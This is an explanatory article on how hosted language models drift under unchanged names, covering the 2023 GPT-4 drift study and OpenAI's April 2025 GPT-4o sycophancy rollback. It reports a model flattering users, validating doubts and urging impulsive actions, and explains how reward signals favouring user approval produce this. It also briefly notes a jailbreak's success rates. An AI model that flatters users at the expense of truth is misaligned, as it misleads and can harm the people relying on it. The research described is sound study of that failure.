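# Behaviour drift in hosted language models and the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

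## How a hosted model can change behind the same name

A hosted language model runs on a company's servers, and people use it over the internet. Most use an app such as ChatGPT, while programmers use an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The company keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so it can change the system at any time without changing the name users see. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a hosted model answers the same prompts, whatever the cause.

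The best-known case dates from April 2025, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, updated a model called GPT-4o. Users complained within days that it agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The name in the app was GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user by agreeing, flattering or validating at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

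### The path of a request

Several pieces of software handle a message before an answer appears, and the provider can change most of them without touching the model.

The provider's software first places a system prompt in front of the user's message. This prompt contains instructions about tone, tools and limits, and app users normally never see it. Changing a few sentences in it can change the model's behaviour substantially. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models for sycophancy on 390 scenarios, once with a baseline system prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to prioritise accuracy. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But on 110 scenarios where some validation was appropriate, the same instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. Providers make such edits to live products without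 changing the model's name. OpenAI did so in January 2026, when it updated the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

In some products, a router then picks which model answers. During 2025, OpenAI sent the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. On 3 October it began sending them to a retrained GPT-5 Instant instead. The model that answered could therefore differ from the one the user had selected, though ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none disclose the routing to programmers in their API responses.

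Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen incoming messages, outgoing answers or both, and can block either. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default while OpenAI's own API does not, so customers of the two services can get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model. A provider can also tighten a classifier without changing the model's name.

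Version names usually track a model's weights. A company sets these weights by training a base model to predict text, then turning it into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI describes two steps in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A provider can repeat post-training and serve the result under the old name. For example, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that on 31 July 2026 the Chinese company replaced the model behind the API name deepseek-v4-flash with one that had the same architecture and size but new post-training. Providers can also quantise a model, or store its weights at lower numerical precision, to make it cheaper to run.

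For reasoning models, the provider also sets how long the model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for a third called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. The release notes list the January cut only in the 4 February entry, so for more than three weeks users who had chosen Extended got less thinking time, with no new model name or release note to explain the change.

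The serving software and hardware are the last things that can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for API customers reports that the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing the weights. Changes at this layer can also affect quality. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at handling pictures, and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. Serving faults at Anthropic had also made answers worse in 2025. The model names stayed the same in all these cases.

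### Why identical requests get different answers

Answers also vary when the provider has changed nothing. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as follows, where z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature:

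P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The serving software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. A higher temperature makes the draw more random. If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the token with the higher logit has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1. Its chance rises to 88% at 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, its chance approaches 100%.

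A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, about −0.31 for the leading token in this example. Some APIs return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with the text. They reveal small shifts in the model's preferences that would not be visible in the text alone. Chauvin and colleagues could get logprobs from only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. An endpoint is one model served by one provider at one API address. OpenAI offers neither logprobs nor a choice of temperature for GPT-6 Astra.

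Much of the variety in a model's answers comes from random sampling, but some remains even at a temperature of 0. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a logit, and that order can depend on what else is in the batch. Successive requests may also run on different processors. Chauvin and colleagues showed the effect in GPT-4.1 by repeatedly sending it the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. The logprob of each possible next token fluctuated around an average. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a fluctuation can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

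A user who gets two different answers to the same question learns almost nothing about whether the provider changed the system. Evidence of drift has to come from comparing the distributions of many answers.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers let programmers request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, usually dated. An alias is a name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. In January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, which serves a small voice model, to a snapshot from December 2025. Programs that called the alias got the new version at once. Anyone who wanted the old version could request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

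The model behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat changed more often. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, and DeepSeek's log lists the dates.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on an instruction-following test up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55% to 71% |
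| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A new model, with the API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a competition mathematics test up from 39.6% to 59.4%; a changed writing style |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with two modes; the alias now meant the mode without extended reasoning |
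| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | An experimental version, one week after the last |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | The regular V3.2 release |

Most of these look like improvements, but a program tuned to the old model's habits can break on a better one just because its writing style or answer length differs. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to yet another model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the alias for retirement in July. The model behind the replacement name, deepseek-v4-flash, also changed. It received the new post-training in July, and in September DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

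Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in a system or its behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and an effective date. DeepSeek gave both for all ten releases, so none was a silent update. Even so, a programmer who never read the log would have had the model change ten times without editing any code. This kind of disclosure helps people who already suspect a change and look up its date.

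A dated snapshot is the usual remedy. OpenAI's API documentation page *ChatGPT-4o* says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". The layers around the model can still change, as they did when image encoding was repaired. Customers also can't easily confirm that the weights are unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues observe that users rely on the consistency of pinned versions but have no practical way to verify it, which led the researchers to work on cheap tests.

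### ChatGPT and the API in April 2025

ChatGPT's users had no such remedy. They chose "GPT-4o" from a menu, or got it by default, and OpenAI decided which version of the model they were using. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. In August 2024 it told users that it would like to describe exactly how the updated model's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

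The April 2025 update to ChatGPT was another change of this kind. In a note on 25 April, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The note gave a date but no version name other than GPT-4o, so the update counts as silent under Abraham and Bucknall's strict wording, even though OpenAI announced it.

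Whether API customers received the same model depended on the name they called. Since August 2024 OpenAI had offered an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, described at launch by the company as pointing to the latest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The alias's documentation page lists no dated snapshots, so customers could not pin an earlier version. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 27 March 2025, it stated in the release notes that the new model was also the newest snapshot of chatgpt-4o-latest. The April note has no such statement. The best evidence from the time is a news report of 26 April, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which states that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. The alias therefore probably served the sycophantic version for some days, but it is unclear when it switched to that version and when OpenAI switched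 it back.

According to a 2025 post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the plain API name gpt-4o pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot from August 2024. Programs that used that snapshot would have missed the April 2025 update.

Even an alias that follows the app can behave differently from it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theory, in fourteen twenty-turn conversations with each system. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as escalation and flattery, through chatgpt-4o-latest as it did in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it referred the user to outside help forty times as often. The sample is small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but grading is unlikely to explain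 a gap of that size. The most likely causes are the app's system prompt and other added layers.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest, the equivalent alias for GPT-5, with another project's August results on the same fourteen opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI began rolling out its retrained GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which may explain the change, but the alias has no dated versions, so there is no way to rerun the August model and check.

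OpenAI still offers an alias of this type, chat-latest. On its documentation page, *Chat Latest*, OpenAI states that it will regularly update the snapshot behind the alias and recommends a different model for production use. The alias appeared in May 2026, and OpenAI most recently moved it to a new snapshot on 24 November.

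## What changed between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4

The best-known measurement of behaviour drift concerns OpenAI's first update to GPT-4. In *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023), OpenAI introduced two snapshots, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and gave developers two weeks' notice that the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them on 27 June. Developers could keep using the March versions by requesting gpt-4-0314 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

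Complaints began almost at once. On 14 June a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that the new GPT-3.5 was much worse in languages such as French, according to Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023). In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, published what looked like proof in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences, many of them for the worse. The press took up the question in headlines such as AIwire's *Is ChatGPT Getting Dumber?* (2023).

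### The tests and the results

Chen and colleagues covered four tasks in the first draft of their paper and eight in the revision. They sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 through the API, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to limit randomness. The results below are from the revision.

| Test | Score | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
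| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that runs as received and passes the tests | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
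| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles written as grids of numbers (467) | Exact matches | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

The models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so the fall in GPT-4's answer rate from 21% to 5% was an improvement. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. With the same questions wrapped in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June.

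Average scores also understated the change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the two versions, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered almost everything in both months, yet 27% of its opinions changed. Random sampling can't account for that, since two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June.

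### The prime numbers

The result that drew the most attention came from the paper's first draft, in which GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number questions had apparently fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Gizmodo reported that the system had gone from being right nearly every time to being right 2.4% of the time.

All 500 numbers in that draft were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

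A little arithmetic shows how much the choice of numbers matters. If p is the share of primes in a test, a the model's accuracy on primes and b its accuracy on composites, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on an all-prime test and 50% on a test that is half primes. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on the first and 50% on the second. Switching from one fixed answer to the other therefore looks like a total collapse on the all-prime test but doesn't change the score on the balanced one.

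In the revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. June GPT-4 scored 51.1% on the combined set, which fits the critics' reading almost exactly. It correctly identified 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes, so its accuracy on primes was still 2.4%.

March GPT-4's 84.0% accuracy does not fit so well with a model that always said "prime", which would have scored 50%. If March GPT-4 was still right on 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites to reach 84.0%.

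The two teams used different composites, which probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes together and excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. That shortcut works on many random composites, because about two thirds of those between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime and about 67% of the composites right, and score 83.7% on the balanced test.

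That is very close to March GPT-4's score, which doesn't prove that the model worked this way, but the published examples are consistent with it. March GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but it also wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3, when 4323 is 3 × 1441. So the March version did more than repeat one answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the models were "equally awful" is too strong for ordinary composites. But a score of 84% on this test is weak evidence that the model could tell a prime from a difficult composite.

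GPT-4's answers also became much shorter. The prompt told it to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version 3.9, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Including the request raised the March version's score by 24 points but barely changed the score of the June version, which ignored it.

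Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but doubted that GPT-4 had really carried out the steps in its March answers. One of those answers contained a list of every prime needed to test whether 19997 is prime, followed by the claim that none of them divided it, with no division done. Chen and colleagues read eight randomly chosen March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as carrying out a method, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this is unclear.

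The happy-number test has a similar weakness. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, and the true count was never above 4. June GPT-4 answered 1 to most of the questions, so its 35.2% accuracy may largely reflect how often the correct answer was 1.

### Code that failed because of its wrapping

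A change in formatting explains the fall in working code from 52% to 10%. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, asked for "the code only", and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The June version usually put three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three more backticks after it. Chat apps use these marks to display code in a box, but a Python interpreter treats them as an error, so the judge rejected the program even if the code was otherwise correct.

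Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft penalised the newer model for adding text meant to be helpful, and never checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and resubmitted the programs. March GPT-4 stayed at 52%, while June GPT-4 rose from 10% to 70%. The June version did better by that measure, although 50 problems are too few to be confident about an 18-point gap. GPT-3.5 had seemed to fall from 22% in March to 2% in June, but with the extra text removed it scored 46% and 48%.

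### Did GPT-4 stop following instructions?

The revised version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" kept its main conclusion but added a broader explanation, arguing that much of the drift came from GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. The June version had ignored the request to think step by step, added text when the prompt asked for code only, and declined to pick an option in the opinion survey.

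"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, using tasks that needed no special knowledge. When told to answer a question about each of 200 research abstracts with yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It handled simple edits, such as adding a comma to each word, about equally well in both months. When the prompt combined two edits, the June version did worse, by 24 percentage points for one pair and 9 for another.

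Some of this evidence is strong, particularly the ignored request for reasoning. The most dramatic number is much weaker than it looks, because June GPT-4 put its answers in square brackets but was marked as failing for writing "Yes" with a capital letter.

GPT-4 improved on one test in the study, which ran Wikipedia questions through LangChain, a software library that requires the model to write its requests in a set format. March GPT-4 often found the right answer but broke the format, so the software returned an error, and it scored 1.2%. June GPT-4 scored 37.8%. OpenAI had trained the June version to produce structured output that other programs could read, which may have helped. GPT-4 seems to have become worse at following some kinds of instructions and better at following others. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

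### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly distinguished capability, which is what a model can do when given a suitable prompt, from behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They explained that models gain capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which companies don't repeat for a routine update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. An update like the one in June should therefore change behaviour a lot and capability little.

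June GPT-4 could still write correct programs, but the backticks it put around them hid this. The prime number results are harder to interpret. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that slightly different prompts could bring out the capability. June GPT-4 scored about 51% whether or not the prompt asked for steps, so neither of those prompts did. Another prompt might have worked, so low scores on a few prompts can't show whether the capability was lost. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that there was "no evidence of capability degradation" is fair, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 had lost nothing.

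The difference between changed behaviour and lost capability may not matter much to a developer whose program has stopped working. A program that sent GPT-4's code straight to a Python interpreter would have succeeded about half the time with the March version and one time in ten with the June version, even though the code itself had probably improved. A few lines to remove the backticks would fix the problem, but the developer would first have to notice the failure and find its cause, perhaps while customers waited. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point, noting that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their purpose and get little comfort from hearing that the model could still do the job if they started again.

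If only the model's behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a small repair may be enough, but if the model has lost a capability, the developer needs another model. The distinction also matters for public claims, because "GPT-4 has become worse at mathematics" is a statement about capability and the study measured behaviour.

### A comparison of two public versions

The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI had named in public, and the March version was still available when the researchers tested the June one. It therefore did not show that OpenAI had secretly changed a fixed model. OpenAI had also announced both the versions and the date of the alias switch, so the switch wasn't a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense.

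Many readers took the study as proof of a rumour that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save computing costs. OpenAI denied the rumour, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that the study was not suggesting this. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

OpenAI updated its June post on 20 July, acknowledging that a new version might do worse on some tasks even when most metrics improved, and gave this as the reason for letting customers pin a snapshot. It extended access to the March versions, which it had planned to end in September 2023, until at least June 2024. It also promised that, for pinned models, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Chen and colleagues' comparison can't test this promise, because that would mean measuring one snapshot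 repeatedly.

Users' complaints can't test it either. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned a popular alternative explanation, that people notice more of a model's faults the longer they use it. Later evidence supports something like this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or reject both. The models' versions were fixed, and they included both GPT-4 snapshots from 2023.

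For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. A change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise, because it was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. Harder questions might explain part of it. The researchers didn't have the prompt text, but after they adjusted for language, length and several measures of difficulty, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. People were apparently judging the same models more harshly as better ones appeared. Complaints alone are therefore poor evidence of drift, though a wave of them is a reason to run a test.

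### Following one model over time

Later researchers have made the repeated measurements that the 2023 study lacked. The most thorough are by Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They asked a pinned snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the same medium-difficulty physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, using the same prompt and settings each time. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant upward or downward trend.

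Using Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths, the researchers found six cycles that stood out and attributed 20.3% of the variation between time points to them. Together, the cycles could move the average score by up to 0.139. The researchers suggested that the provider might use cheaper methods to serve the model when demand is high.

This part of the result is doubtful. The analysis tested nearly 90 cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of standing out by accident, so about four should have stood out even if there were no rhythm. The total variation is also close to what random sampling would produce. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling alone should give averages of ten a variance of 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The strengths of the six cycles add up to 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total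 is 0.0069, so time of day can explain almost none of it. The absence of a trend is better supported, although it rests on a single question.

A smaller check on a newer model also found no strong evidence of drift. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) tested the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 on 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026, and again in August. In June, a rerun on a small subset of the tasks had found a gap of 14 points (0.63 against 0.77), which shows how easily a small sample can suggest a change.

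*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) reports the largest swings. For 18 months, the researchers asked GPT models to predict the band gap of various compounds, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. The typical error strayed from its own average by at most 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They traced the GPT-4o figure to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024, so it resembles the 2023 case, in which a new version replaced the old one under the same name. The smaller figures may include ordinary randomness, which the study doesn't separate from changes by the provider.

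*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how large that randomness can be. Huang put identical questions about moral dilemmas to three models on two occasions, days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. Luna's answers changed in both directions about equally, so its average position moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

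Huang also reports a case in which a model's behaviour drifted while its recorded identifier stayed the same. This is closer to what GPT-4's users suspected in 2023, though the cause may not have been a change to the weights.

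## How training made GPT-4o more sycophantic

GPT-4o's behaviour changed in April 2025 because OpenAI released new weights after another round of post-training. In an account published a week after the release, OpenAI blamed the change mostly on the reinforcement learning stage.

At that stage, several reward signals contribute to an answer's score. OpenAI says they are meant to measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shape the finished model.

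OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one updated model. In April the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. The feedback adjustment added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

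According to OpenAI, the combined changes weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic. OpenAI still considers such feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one whether an answer helped them or merely pleased them.

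### A worked example

The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum. If an answer scores r_1 to r_n on n signals, and the weights w_1 to w_n add up to 1, its total reward is

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

OpenAI has not published its formula or its weights, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two signals, with weight w on user feedback and 1 − w on the primary signal. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their total rewards are

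R(candid) = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

R(flattering) = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. Suppose w starts at 0 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to it.

| Changes adopted | w | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Under 0.01% |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 2% |
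| Both | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 88% |

Each team would correctly find that the candid answer still wins with its own change alone, but the two changes together reverse the result.

The last column uses a standard idealised formula that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies to sycophancy. After training, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by exp(βR), where R is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The table assumes that both answers start out equally likely and that β is 50. With both changes, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.04 higher, but its odds rise to exp(50 × 0.04), or about 7 to 1. Real training only approximates this formula, but a small difference in reward can still produce a large difference in behaviour.

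Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, and OpenAI has not explained how they might have weakened the primary one. One possibility is that new training data made the primary signal worse at distinguishing flattering answers from the alternatives. If a flattering answer scores L points lower than the alternative on the primary signal and G points higher on user feedback, it earns the higher combined reward when w exceeds L / (L + G). In the example, L is 0.2 and G is 0.4, so the threshold is one third. If L fell to 0.1, the threshold would drop to one fifth, even if the weights on the two signals stayed the same.

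### Why human ratings favour agreement

Researchers had connected human ratings with sycophancy well before the April update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which a crowd worker had marked the better one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the worker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a worker would prefer an answer. However, no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful answers.

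Companies use such choices to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

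Training against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work because the user liked it and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports preliminary experiments in which a public reward model had little effect on sycophantic feedback.

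Shapira and colleagues offer a reason for the mixed results. Under mild optimisation, training makes a model more sycophantic on a question if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To measure how often this happens, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

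*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a weaker general preference for agreement than this history might suggest. It measured how much more often people chose the more validating of two answers than the less validating one in three sets of human choices. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference appeared in cases where the user was right.

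The datasets differed most when a user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that having people rate answers to their own questions increases sycophancy, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The Arena result fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

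### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the commenters. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

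Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But those who discussed their own conflicts with it rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A thumbs-up after such a conversation would have rewarded an answer that made the user less willing to repair the relationship. The version published in Science by Cheng and colleagues (2026) has three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and similar conclusions.

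People may not want more flattery than chatbots already give them, though. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. In a separate test, simulated users repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers. The "objective" version finished with 81.9% correct, against 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. The human participants nevertheless gave the objective version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

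The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. The objective version's tone may also have put people off, since its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit using answers written at five levels of validation. In most conditions, people considered the two most sycophantic levels less warm than moderate support.

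These results make the April update harder to explain, because its flattery was extreme enough to annoy many users. A reward model trained mainly on ordinary answers might learn that more validation is better and have few examples of where approval starts to fall. Reinforcement learning could then push the language model past that point. Nobody has published evidence that this happened to GPT-4o, but it is compatible with OpenAI's first statement, in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

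Ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude also suggest that immediate approval can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The proportion was well below average when users had actually acted on Claude's distorting influence or adopted its value judgements, but still above average when they had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed that they had been misled.

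### Training on user feedback

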